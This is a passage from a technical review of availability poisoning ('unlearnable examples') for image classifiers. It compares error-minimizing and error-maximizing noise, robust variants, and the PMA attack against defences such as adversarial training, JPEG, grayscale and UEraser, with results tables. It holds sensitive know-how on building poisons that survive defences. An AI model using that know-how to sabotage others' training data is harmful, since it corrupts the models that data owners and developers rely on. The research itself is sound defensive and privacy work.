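Under adversarial training, the new noise lowers robust accuracy by 13 points but raises clean accuracy by 6, so it fails by clean accuracy, the usual score for availability poisons. Even under ordinary training, it leaves the victim with 75.92% clean accuracy. The original error-minimizing noise doesn't reduce robust accuracy at all, so lowering a surrogate's loss isn't enough to reduce it, and the surrogate also has to supply features that survive the victim's training.

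Error-maximizing noise lowered robust accuracy by about ten points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which doesn't fit the theoretical claim that it does no harm. In that experiment, Tao and colleagues made both kinds of noise with the same type of slightly robust surrogate. Robust accuracy fell from 57.15% to 46.71% with error-maximizing noise and to 38.17% with hypocritical noise. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 28.38% to 26.19% and 21.51%, respectively. Hypocritical noise did more harm on both datasets, which agrees with the theory.

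Training with a larger radius restores the lost robustness. In the model, the victim needs a radius of ε + η to remove the weak features from the hypocritical data. For any data, training with a radius of 2ε bounds the robust loss, because every point within ε of the original image lies within 2ε of the poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 14/255 raised robust accuracy to 52.92%, slightly above the level for clean data, but lowered clean accuracy to 80.00%.

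### Poisons built to survive

REM, the robust error-minimizing variant, includes the victim's defence in the poisoner's own optimization. Fu and colleagues solve

minimize over θ: the average of min over δᵘ, max over δᵃ, of L(f(x + δᵘ + δᵃ; θ), y),

where δᵘ is the poison, with budget ρᵤ, and δᵃ is a simulated training perturbation, with radius ρₐ.

The method can't work if ρₐ is as large as ρᵤ. The simulated perturbation could then be δᵃ = −δᵘ, which cancels the poison, so the worst loss would never be lower than the loss on the clean image. The same cancellation gives the bound on clean risk. The poisoner therefore has to assume that the victim's radius is smaller than the poison's budget.

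REM also needs to withstand the random changes that victims normally make to images during training, so Fu and colleagues average the loss over such changes while computing the noise. For a poison designed for a radius of 4/255 and a victim that trains adversarially at 2/255, this step lowers the victim's accuracy from 91.76% to 30.69%.

A poison designed for a larger radius ρₐ is weaker under ordinary training. An ordinarily trained victim reaches 15.18% accuracy when ρₐ = 0 and 27.09% when ρₐ = 4/255. (Li and colleagues also list 15.18% for REM, so their figure probably belongs to a version made without simulated perturbations.) Under adversarial training at 4/255, the ρₐ = 4/255 version leaves a ResNet-18 at 48.16% and a ResNet-50 at 40.65%, but a DenseNet-121 reaches 81.48%, less than two percentage points below its accuracy on clean data.

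SEM, the faster and more stable version of REM, extends the same family. MI-UE, introduced in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, keeps the alternation between training the surrogate and updating the noise, but replaces the noise's objective. It makes the features of images in the same class as similar as possible and separates them from those of other classes. EntF, which Wen and colleagues published in 2023, mixes the features of different classes, so it belongs to neither main family. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* compares these poisons on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

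| Training radius | Clean data | REM | SEM | EntF | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.45% | 22.94% | 14.78% | 91.96% | 9.95% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 30.64% | 19.41% | 81.38% | 17.39% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 39.45% | 29.77% | 77.95% | 31.79% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 81.91% | 86.82% | 76.84% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 85.99% | 85.99% | 75.72% | 70.56% |

REM and SEM work against adversarial training with a radius of up to half the poison's budget and have little or no effect beyond that. A victim can defeat either one by increasing the training radius from 4/255 to 6/255.

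Compared with clean data, EntF lowers the victim's accuracy by about ten points at every adversarial training radius, and by very little under ordinary training. The paper describes it as effective only against large radii, although the drop is about as large at 2/255 as at 8/255. The other poisons do far more damage than EntF at 2/255.

MI-UE is the only poison in the table that does serious damage at 6/255, and it still lowers the victim's accuracy by 14.5 points at the full 8/255. This damage is compatible with the bound, which implies that a network that misclassifies 29% of clean images must fail on at least 29% of poisoned ones under the worst perturbation. Adversarially trained networks often fail on more than that.

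*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under PGD-based adversarial training, a drop of 21.5 points. That implies a clean score of 96%, which is typical of ordinary training, so some of the drop is probably the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses even on clean data.

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the error-maximizing approach with DUNE, a robust poison that combines two kinds of noise. The first is class-targeted noise at 8/255, made with five saved networks as surrogates and the same label shift as in the original recipe. The second shifts the red, green and blue levels identically for all images of a class, and also aims at the wrong class. After adversarial training on the combination, a ResNet-18 reaches 24.96% accuracy, the lowest among the 13 poisons in the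 paper's comparison.

The colour shift provides nearly all of this resistance. Wang and colleagues measured the victim's accuracy at 78.91% with one surrogate and 77.50% with five when they used only the class-targeted noise, but at 42.47% and 28.96% when they used only the colour shift. They limit the shift by measures of visual similarity rather than by ε, so small per-pixel perturbations may not be able to undo it. OPS, which changes a single pixel, also falls outside the usual limit, and the victim's accuracy under it is 40.28% in the same comparison.

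The 24.96% is also hard to compare with MI-UE's 70.56% because the victims were probably trained at different radii. SEM scores 32.43% in the DUNE comparison. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, it scores 29.77% at a radius of 4/255 and over 85% at the two larger radii. Wang and colleagues therefore probably trained their victims at a radius closer to 4/255 than to 8/255. At 4/255, MI-UE scores 31.79%, so DUNE may still be the stronger poison, but its lead is probably far smaller than 46 points.

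Among poisons that stay within the pixel budget, those that withstand adversarial training best are extensions of error-minimizing noise. Unlike error-maximizing noise, error-minimizing noise can still work with an adversarially trained surrogate.

### What the defence costs

In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 lowers accuracy by 5 points on clean CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on the ImageNet subset. At 8/255, the drop on CIFAR-10 grows to about 9 points in both Tao and colleagues' 2021 results and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. Training at the full radius that the theorem recommends therefore reduces accuracy substantially, especially on tasks with many classes.

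A victim who knows which poison was used can lose less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues reached 92.16% accuracy against the class-targeted poison with a radius of 1/255, only 2.5 points below ordinary training on clean data. The best result against error-minimizing noise was 88.62%, 6 points below clean training. Against MI-UE, adversarial training at the full radius gives 70.56%, about 24 points below.

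The defence also multiplies the computation needed for training. With ten PGD steps per update, each epoch takes eleven passes through the data instead of one, so 100 epochs take 1,100. Making an error-maximizing poison with a single restart takes about 290 passes, including training the surrogate, and the poisoner only has to do it once. The victim has to repeat adversarial training for every model it trains.

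A victim who doesn't know the poison may have to try several radii, which Tao and colleagues list as one of the defence's limitations. Each trial is a full training run, and the victim needs clean labeled images to tell which run worked best.

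## Augmentation, compression and purification

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy on clean images. A victim can instead make larger changes to the training images that leave the subject recognizable, such as blurring, compressing or removing colour. If an altered image still shows a dog but the noise no longer predicts the label, the network has to learn from the dog. These methods lack the guarantee behind adversarial training, since the clean image may not be among the altered versions.

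### Standard augmentations

In 2021, Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues each tested their own poison against augmentations that developers already use to improve accuracy:

- Cutout blanks out a square in each picture.
- Mixup overlays two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and blends the labels to match.
- Fast AutoAugment applies a policy that an automatic search found beforehand. Huang and colleagues used one that changes contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation and includes Cutout.

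Fowl and colleagues also tried Gaussian smoothing, which blurs each picture. These are the clean test accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with all poisons at 8/255:

| Extra augmentation | Error-minimizing, sample-wise | Error-minimizing, class-wise | Error-maximizing, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.93% | 16.42% | 7.25% |
| Cutout | 19.30% | 14.62% | 8.11% |
| Mixup | 58.51% | 17.63% | 15.86% |
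| CutMix | 22.40% | 16.19% | 10.09% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70% | 22.89% | — |
| Gaussian smoothing | — | — | 11.94% |

Mixup raises accuracy by nearly 39 points against sample-wise error-minimizing noise but by less than 9 against the class-targeted poison, and part of that smaller gain only brings the victim model up to chance. Mixup therefore widens the accuracy gap between the two poisons from about 13 points without augmentation to 43. Cutout and CutMix barely change the gap.

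The two papers' pipelines, however, differ in more than how long the victim models trained. Fowl and colleagues applied random image transformations while making their noise, so it already had to remain effective under them, while the original error-minimizing recipe has no such step.

Class-wise error-minimizing noise resists Mixup far better than the sample-wise kind, probably because of how the noise blends. If Mixup combines two poisoned pictures in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, the noise in the result is

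λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂.

With one pattern per class, the blended noise combines two familiar patterns in the same proportions as the blended label, so it still predicts the label exactly. With a separate pattern for each picture, the network is trained on a new combination every time. The class-targeted noise is also sample-wise, so its resistance needs another explanation. Perhaps the cat features that the poisoner adds to every dog picture are regular enough to survive the blending.

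Cutout probably fails because the noise is redundant. Huang and colleagues blanked out 16-by-16-pixel squares, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture, which left the noise on the other three quarters. In a separate test, they put a class-wise pattern on only a 16-by-16 patch at a random place in each picture, and accuracy still reached only 19.19%. An 8-by-8 patch did little harm, with accuracy at 87.23%.

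Class-wise noise resists augmentation much better when everyone uses the same pattern for each class. Huang and colleagues made two patterns per class and gave each picture one of them at random. Accuracy was 25.41% under ordinary training, but Fast AutoAugment raised it to 56.20%, compared with 22.89% for a single pattern. Class-wise noise would therefore lose much of its resistance if data owners each computed their own.

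### Grayscale and JPEG

Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, argue that simple compression defeats all 12 of the poisons they tested. Their approach compresses the training pictures, for instance by converting them to grayscale or saving them as JPEG files. They ran both families through the same pipeline on CIFAR-10:

| Poison | No defence | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
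| Error-minimizing | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% |

Grayscale conversion removes almost all the effect of the error-minimizing poison but recovers less than one point of accuracy against the error-maximizing one, leaving the two victims 84 points apart. With JPEG compression, accuracy is 2.4 points lower for the error-minimizing poison than for the error-maximizing one. A victim who doesn't know which poison was used can choose JPEG and get over 81% accuracy either way. This is close to the accuracy of adversarial training at the full radius, and JPEG adds almost no computation.

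Liu, Zhao and Larson attribute the difference to how thoroughly the surrogate was trained. According to them, a barely trained surrogate produces low-frequency noise (smooth patches spanning many pixels), while a fully trained one produces high-frequency noise (grain that changes from pixel to pixel). Grayscale conversion should therefore counter the first kind and JPEG compression the second.

JPEG compression can remove fine-grained noise through rounding. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are generally larger for finer waves. If a fine wave has strength 52 in the original picture, the noise adds 6, and the step is 40, then both 52 and 58 round to 40, which removes the noise from that wave.

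Gaussian smoothing also weakens fine grain, yet the victim of the class-targeted poison still had an accuracy of only 11.94%. The frequency explanation can still hold, because smoothing shrinks a wave without removing it. If smoothing halves the strengths in the example to 26 and 29, the noise still makes a difference of 3, which a network can learn to amplify. The blur may also have been too weak.

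The link between smooth noise and grayscale is less direct. Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, usually 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Noise of +8 on red and blue and −8 on green changes this average by −1.4, while noise of +8 on all three colours changes it by 8. Grayscale therefore removes differences between colours, whether they are smooth or fine, but a smooth change in brightness would remain.

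Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning the Unlearnable* that keeping just one of the three colour channels also removes much of the error-minimizing poison's effect, even though that channel still carries its noise at full strength. This is probably because the three channels of a photograph mostly rise and fall together, so a network can easily detect a small mismatch between them. When only one channel is left, the network likely can't distinguish a smooth change from the picture's own light and shade.

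Error-maximizing and error-minimizing noise differ in both surrogate and objective, so comparing them can't show which of the two determines the kind of noise. Hypocritical noise helps because it lowers the loss, as error-minimizing noise does, but comes from a frozen, fully trained surrogate. When Qin and colleagues applied the compression methods, JPEG worked best against hypocritical noise, with 84.77% accuracy. Grayscale worked best against error-minimizing noise and its robust variant, REM, which both use a surrogate that trains alongside the noise. The best operation therefore varies with the surrogate, as Liu, Zhao and Larson claim. They also display noise computed with each loss at successive stages of a surrogate's training, though readers have to judge its frequency by eye. A stronger test would apply grayscale to error-maximizing noise from a barely trained surrogate.

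Grayscale also does not reliably reach 93.01%. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, a model trained with grayscale on data containing error-minimizing noise reached only 78.05%. On CIFAR-100, grayscale reached 54.92%, about 20 points below ordinary training on clean data. Colour may matter more for distinguishing a hundred classes.

### Searching for the hardest augmentation

Qin and colleagues combine augmentation with the idea behind adversarial training. Their defence, UEraser, solves

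minimize over θ: the average of max L(F(T(x); θ), y), the maximum running over transformations T.

For each picture, the defense makes five randomly transformed versions, computes the loss on each, and trains on the one with the highest loss. A network that relies on the noise has a high loss when a transformation disrupts that noise, so the defense picks versions that force the network to learn something else.

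Each transformation distorts the picture with a fractal pattern, applies a randomly chosen standard augmentation, and swaps the colour channels. Against error-minimizing noise, a random standard augmentation with channel swapping gives 69.24% accuracy, and adding the fractal distortion raises it to 90.78%. Choosing the hardest of five versions in the early part of training raises it to 93.38%. Doing so throughout a 300-epoch run gives 95.24%, slightly above the 94.78% for ordinary training on clean data, probably because of the longer training and stronger augmentation.

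A larger noise budget helps the poisoner somewhat. When Qin and colleagues tripled the budget of error-minimizing noise to 24/255, accuracy with UEraser fell from 93.38% to 84.59%. Without a defence, the larger budget made almost no difference (21.24% and 21.05%), so accuracy without a defence gives little indication of how well a poison will survive one.

UEraser needs 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, rather than the usual 60 or so. If the search covers the first 50 epochs, the network processes the equivalent of about 400 copies of the dataset, compared with 1,100 for 100 epochs of adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

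Qin and colleagues also tested hypocritical noise, against which UEraser reached 87.59% accuracy. They report the undefended accuracy for that noise as 72.12% in one table and 23.69% in another, so it is unclear how much accuracy UEraser restored. They did not test error-maximizing noise.

### Both families under the same augmentations

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) compare both families in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, where they reran UEraser alongside their own defence, GAA. UEraser draws at random from three hand-picked transformations. GAA chooses among up to 18 operations, including shearing, colour changes and blur, and uses gradients to find combinations that disrupt the poison.

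GAA first trains a surrogate on the poisoned pictures until it fits them, so that it relies on the noise as a victim would. It then freezes this network and adjusts a policy π, which sets the probability and strength of each operation, to

maximize over π: L(F(T(x)), y) − 0.1·R₁ − 0.1·R₂.

Here T is the transformation that the policy produces. R₁ measures how much T changes the features that a separate, pretrained network extracts from the picture, and R₂ measures how much T changes the pixels. Without these penalties, the search could raise the loss by destroying the picture. To compute gradients, GAA applies all the operations at once and takes a weighted average of the results. During the victim's training, it samples single operations instead.

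The learned policy wasn't enough by itself. When Dang and colleagues simply trained a victim with it, clean accuracy stayed near 25%, because some of the sampled combinations left the noise readable. They therefore adopted UEraser's practice of drawing several versions and keeping the hardest one during the first 50 epochs. With that schedule for both defences, they got these results on CIFAR-10:

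| Defence | Victim | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEraser | ResNet-18 | 91.93% | 83.88% | 88.39% |
| UEraser | ResNet-50 | 92.44% | 86.13% | 89.10% |
| UEraser | MobileNetV2 | 90.22% | 81.31% | 87.50% |
| GAA | ResNet-18 | 95.57% | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| GAA | ResNet-50 | 96.15% | 83.09% | 83.17% |
| GAA | MobileNetV2 | 91.59% | 76.91% | 87.99% |

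Under UEraser, error-minimizing noise is harder to remove than error-maximizing noise on all three networks, by 3 to 6 points. The 2021 Mixup results suggested the opposite. But the difference is small compared with the variation between pipelines. Qin and colleagues report 93.38% for UEraser against error-minimizing noise on a ResNet-18, 9.5 points more than Dang and colleagues found.

The GAA results are harder to interpret. On ResNet-18, accuracy is exactly the same for both poisons under GAA, and also under a control that samples operations at random (77.29% for both). The two ties suggest that someone copied figures from one column to the other. On ResNet-50, the two poisons are within a tenth of a point of each other, while on MobileNetV2 accuracy is 11 points lower for error-minimizing noise. Dang and colleagues searched for the policy on error-minimizing data and applied it unchanged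 to the other poison, which should have made error-minimizing noise easier to remove, but these figures show it to be at least as hard to remove.

GAA is a weaker defence than UEraser in five of the six comparisons, even though it can choose from more operations. Dang and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when they approximate gradients through non-differentiable operations.

### Purification

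With augmentation, the network still trains on whatever poison remains, whereas purification tries to restore the clean picture before training begins. The victim can do this with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing random noise step by step. The victim adds enough random noise to a poisoned picture to mask the poison, then uses the model to reconstruct the picture.

Such a reconstruction tends to keep the coarse layout and generate new fine detail. If the frequency explanation is right, the reconstruction should erase the fine grain of error-maximizing noise more easily than the smooth patches of error-minimizing noise. Testing this prediction would require purifying both poisons with the same model and the same amount of added noise. The method is also limited in practice because the diffusion model has to learn from clean pictures, and a victim with many clean pictures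 of the right kind has less need for the poisoned ones.

A limited leak can also break a protection whose workings are hidden, according to the title of *BridgePure* (2024). For example, a victim might obtain clean and poisoned versions of a few pictures and train a model to undo the change. If a platform poisons each photo as it arrives, a victim can collect such pairs by uploading their own clean photos and downloading the poisoned versions. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise is the hardest kind to apply to photos as they arrive, because it needs the whole dataset at once.

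### Poisons that anticipate augmentation

A poisoner can apply the victim's likely augmentations while computing the noise and keep only noise that still works after them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* lists ARMOR (2026), a method that aims to protect unlearnable examples from data augmentation.

Adapting a poison to UEraser in advance has had little success. Qin and colleagues recomputed error-minimizing noise through different combinations of UEraser's transformations. The most resistant version used the fractal distortion and channel swapping, and it lowered the defended victim's accuracy from 93.38% to 89.07%. Noise computed through all three transformations lowered it only to 90.79% and was a much weaker poison under ordinary training, where the victim reached 44.26% accuracy instead of 21.21%. Qin and colleagues suspect that a poisoner can do little in advance because the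 cropping and geometric changes leave only part of the noise in each picture.

It is unclear which family benefits more from this approach. Liu, Zhao and Larson tested compression-aware versions of error-minimizing noise and of synthetic noise, but not of error-maximizing noise. Fowl and colleagues made their noise with and without random transformations, but did not compare the two versions under Mixup or any other defence.

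Error-minimizing noise may benefit more from anticipating a transformation. Its surrogate can train on the transformed pictures and learn to recognize whatever survives, just as REM's surrogate adapts to adversarial perturbations. The surrogate for error-maximizing noise is frozen, so the poisoner can only search for features that it already recognizes after the transformation. Error-minimizing noise also has more to gain, since grayscale conversion removes nearly all of its effect. Dang and colleagues note that a data owner could design noise to survive grayscale, but argue that GAA would then shift towards other operations that still raise the surrogate's loss. They leave the experiment to future work. The victim has the advantage here, because the poisoner has to choose which augmentations to anticipate before publishing the pictures, and the victim can choose a different one afterwards.

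## When only part of the data is poisoned

In most of the experiments so far, the noise covered the victim's whole training set. A real victim will often have some clean images too, perhaps from another website or from before the owner began adding noise. High accuracy then doesn't necessarily mean the poison failed. If a poisoner adds noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 and the victim's network still reaches 87% accuracy, the 10,000 clean images might have produced that accuracy by themselves.

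A fairer test trains one network on all the images and another on only the clean ones, then compares their accuracy. If they are equally accurate, the poisoned images added nothing, which is all that many data owners want. A saboteur needs the network trained on all the images to be much less accurate than the one trained on clean images.

### Poisoning a random share

Yu and colleagues report this comparison for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the poisoned images drawn at random from all ten classes:

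| Share poisoned | Clean images alone | Clean plus error-minimizing | Clean plus error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% |

When 90% of the data is poisoned, the error-minimizing images add 2.6 points. Clean versions of the same 45,000 images would have added about 12, so the poisoned ones provide roughly a fifth of the benefit.

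The last column matches the results of Fowl and colleagues to within rounding, so Yu and colleagues probably copied it. In the original experiment, clean images alone gave 87.9% rather than 86.5%. With that baseline, the gain from error-maximizing images at 80% falls from 1.7 points to 0.3, the same as for error-minimizing images. The next table therefore compares each result with the clean-only run from the same paper, showing the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the victim adds the poisoned images.

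| Share poisoned | Error-minimizing, Huang and colleagues (sample-wise) | Error-minimizing, Yu and colleagues | Error-maximizing, Fowl and colleagues | Error-maximizing on ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | — | +2.6 | +3.0 | +2.6 |
| 80% | +2.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 60% | +2.1 | — | — | — |
| 50% | — | +0.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| 40% | +0.5 | — | — | — |
| 20% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

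Fowl and colleagues claim that their error-maximizing images don't significantly improve on clean data alone and often make the result worse, whereas error-minimizing images remain slightly helpful. This holds when at least half the images are clean, though the harm is slight. On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of poison then differ by less than a point, so the choice between them hardly matters to a victim. When clean images are scarce, the error-maximizing images help too, and their gain of 3.0 points is the largest in the table.

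Some of the gains may come from longer training rather than from the poisoned images' content. A network that trains on a fifth of the images makes a fifth as many weight updates per epoch, so if both runs lasted the same number of epochs, the network with the larger dataset trained for longer. The clean-only scores also vary between papers. With 10,000 clean images, Huang and colleagues report 84.3% and Fowl and colleagues 87.9%, a wider gap than any gain in the table.

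The clean images in a partly poisoned dataset can keep accuracy high without stopping the network from learning the noise. Huang and colleagues trained networks on such data, using class-wise noise (one pattern per class). They then added the pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class to each clean test image and counted how often the network switched to that class. With error-maximizing noise on just 20% of the training images, the network switched more than 75% of the time. Error-minimizing and random noise had to cover at least 80% of the images to reach a similar rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that error-maximizing images influence training more because they are hard to fit.

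### Partial coverage with a pretrained victim

Pretrained networks resist error-minimizing noise even when every image is poisoned, and they also learn more from a partly poisoned dataset. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images. REM is the robust variant of error-minimizing noise, and BAIT is the poison Li and colleagues designed for pretrained networks.

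| Share poisoned | Clean images alone | Plus error-minimizing | Plus REM | Plus BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.97% | 83.41% | 83.79% | 82.94% |
| 50% | 80.02% | 83.04% | 82.69% | 81.11% |
| 80% | 73.88% | 80.52% | 81.09% | 74.95% |
| 90% | 67.57% | 77.28% | 79.81% | 71.88% |

Li and colleagues describe the increases as small and conclude that the network learns little from the poisoned images. This fits most of the BAIT results, but images with error-minimizing noise add almost 10 points at 90% coverage. The network reaches 84.10% when all the images are clean, so the poisoned images provide nearly 60% of the gain that clean versions would have, compared with about a fifth for a network trained from scratch. An owner whose images end up in a fine-tuning set therefore can't assume that the noise makes them useless. Li and colleagues didn't test an error-maximizing poison here or at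 full coverage.

### Poisoning a whole class

The poison works much better when it covers every image of a class. Yu and colleagues chose one, three or five CIFAR-10 classes at random and added error-minimizing noise to all their training images:

| Classes poisoned | Accuracy on poisoned classes | Accuracy on clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 93.8% |

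When a random half of the training images is poisoned, the victim's accuracy across all classes is 92.8%. When the poisoned half consists of five whole classes instead, average accuracy falls to about 48%.

The difference comes from the clean examples. If the poisoner adds noise to every bird picture in the training set, the network can label them all correctly by detecting the noise. It then assigns clean birds in the test set to other classes. If the poisoner adds noise to a random 90% of the training set, about 500 of the 5,000 bird pictures stay clean, and the network has to learn what birds look like to label those correctly.

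When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the bird class, the network mistook birds for other classes but didn't start mistaking other classes for birds. Class-wise noise worked better than sample-wise noise and left almost no test birds correctly classified. They also added patterns computed on ImageNet to the airplane, car, ship and truck classes. The network failed to learn those four classes but learned the other six normally.

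Poisoning a single class would suit someone who wants to protect one sensitive category, such as patients with a particular disease, without spoiling the rest of a dataset. But the protection is easy to notice when a model scores 94% on most classes and 2% on one. The victim can then look for clean examples of just that class.

### Faces

In face recognition, each person is a class, so someone who adds noise to all their photos covers a whole class while changing very little of the dataset. The WebFace experiments use this setting, with 50 protected people among 10,575, or about 0.5% of the identities. The published WebFace results also allow the closest comparison of the two families under whole-class coverage, since neither Yu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tried error-maximizing noise on single CIFAR-10 classes.

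| Noise on the 50 people | Data used to make the noise | Recognition of the 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 100 people from CelebA | 16% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | network pretrained on WebFace | 8% |
| Synthetic | none | 13.6% |

In the error-minimizing experiment, people whose photos have no noise are recognized about 86% of the time. Fowl and colleagues halve the remaining recognition rate with the error-maximizing poison, but they had a large advantage over Huang and colleagues because their surrogate had trained on the same collection of faces. A fair test would give both methods the same auxiliary data. Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise uses no face data and still scores slightly better than error-minimizing noise, so the objective may matter less here than covering all of a person's photos.

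It is a little surprising that the class-targeted poison works so well. It pushes one person's photos towards another person. If the other person's photos are clean, the network is trained on similar features under two names, which should lead it to learn the protected person's real face. The 8% result suggests that this conflict helps the victim very little.

Even at 8% accuracy, about one photo in twelve is still identified correctly. Both experiments also assume that no clean photo of a protected person reaches the training set. This is unrealistic for most adults, since old pictures stay online and friends upload new ones. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a modest number of clean examples restores much of the accuracy, although neither group tested how many clean photos of a face that would take.

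A further limitation affects face verification, where a system compares faces instead of identifying them. Error-minimizing noise on all of WebFace ruined verification, but when Huang and colleagues poisoned only the 50 people's photos, the network still matched those photos well, though less well than other people's. It had learned from the 10,525 clean identities how to describe faces, including those of people it hadn't learned to identify. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 identities were enough to train a good face-feature network. A face-search company could therefore match a new photo of a protected person to a stored one, even if its model had never learned to identify that person.

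### Poisons designed for partial coverage

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tried to harm a victim who also trains on clean images. They argue that the usual two-level objective conflicts with itself in this situation, because the poisoner wants a high loss on clean images while the victim's training lowers the loss on clean images of the same kind.

Their Parameter Matching Attack (PMA) replaces the high-loss goal with a set of bad weights to aim for. It repeats three steps:

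1. Train one network for a step on clean images plus the owner's images with random wrong labels. Its weights are the target.
2. Train a second network for a step on clean images plus the owner's noisy images with their true labels, as the victim would.
3. Adjust the noise to bring the second network's weights closer to the first's.

The distance in the third step is

‖θ′ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁‖² / ‖θ′ₜ₊₁ − θ′ₜ‖²,

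where θ′ are the target weights and θ the weights from noisy data. The denominator is the size of the target's latest step, which keeps the measure useful late in training, when the weights barely move. The owner doesn't know which clean images the victim has, so PMA uses other images from the same distribution as a stand-in.

Yu and Sakuma compared PMA with both main families of poison on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual one. A ResNet-18 trained on the full clean dataset reaches 94.1% accuracy.

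| Share poisoned | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing, class-targeted | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 87.2% | 60.2% |
| 100% | 19.2% | 8.2% | 19.4% |

When 80% of the images are poisoned, accuracy is 1.3 to 3.7 points lower with the class-targeted poison than with the error-minimizing one on all four datasets in the paper. At 40% and 60%, neither poison is consistently more effective. Both lose most of their effect on overall accuracy once a fifth of the images are clean.

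The paper doesn't report accuracy for the clean subset alone, but the earlier experiments allow a rough estimate. In the three papers with matched runs, training on 10,000 clean images instead of 50,000 lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points. A similar drop here would put the clean-only score between 83% and 87%. By that estimate, the error-minimizing images add about 4 to 8 points at 80% coverage, and the class-targeted ones add between 0 and 4. PMA lowers the victim's accuracy by more than 20 points, so it does active harm, which neither main family does.

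This result requires the larger budget. At 80% coverage, PMA leaves the victim with 78.0% accuracy at 16/255 and 90.9% at 8/255, which is probably no worse than training on the clean images alone. A budget of 25/255 lets each colour value move by about a tenth of its range, and noise of that size is much harder to hide. PMA must also cover a large share of the data. With only 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy is 88.4% even at the largest budget.

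A victim who keeps track of where the images came from can escape PMA. Yu and Sakuma trained a separate network on each source and tested it on clean images. A network trained only on poisoned images does very badly, and this check identified every poisoned source. The victim can then drop those sources and train on the rest, though the check requires extra training and some clean labeled test images. Yu and Sakuma still count this as a partial success for the data owner, because the victim doesn't use the owner's images.

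## What a network learns from each poison

Low accuracy on clean images doesn't show what the victim's network learned instead of the task. In 2021 the inventors of the two poisons explained this differently. According to Huang and colleagues, error-minimizing noise brings the loss on an image so close to zero that the network has "nothing" to learn from the image. Fowl and colleagues argue that the network does learn from error-maximizing noise, because the noise adds real features of one class to images labeled as another.

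### Features that people can't see

The wrong-class explanation depends on an earlier claim about adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

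average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input break its agreement with the label. The weak features in Tao and colleagues' Gaussian model are non-robust. Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features, because any agreement with the label lowers the loss.

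To show that non-robust features are real, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a trained network assigned it to some other class t, then changed the label to t. Nearly every label in the new dataset looks wrong to a person. Yet a fresh network trained on it scored 63.3% on clean test images when t was random, and 43.7% when t was a fixed function of the original class. A network trained on the ordinary dataset scored 95.3%.

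The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed map is stronger evidence than the higher accuracy with random targets. Under the fixed map, everything visible in a picture points to the wrong class, so the network can only have learned the right one from the noise. With random targets, a little of the accuracy can come from visible features that the perturbation happens to strengthen.

A class-targeted error-maximizing poison contains the same kind of images as the fixed-map dataset but keeps the original labels. Dog pictures with cat-directed noise are still labeled "dog", so they should teach the network to classify cats as dogs.

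### Tests of the wrong-class explanation

Fowl and colleagues first checked whether the victim learns the poisoned images. After training, a ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of them correctly. Without the noise, it classified only 6.16% of the same images correctly, about the same as for new test images. The victim had evidently not memorized what the pictures show. Clean pictures act as adversarial examples for this network. Random noise of the same size does little harm, so the size of the change can't be the reason.

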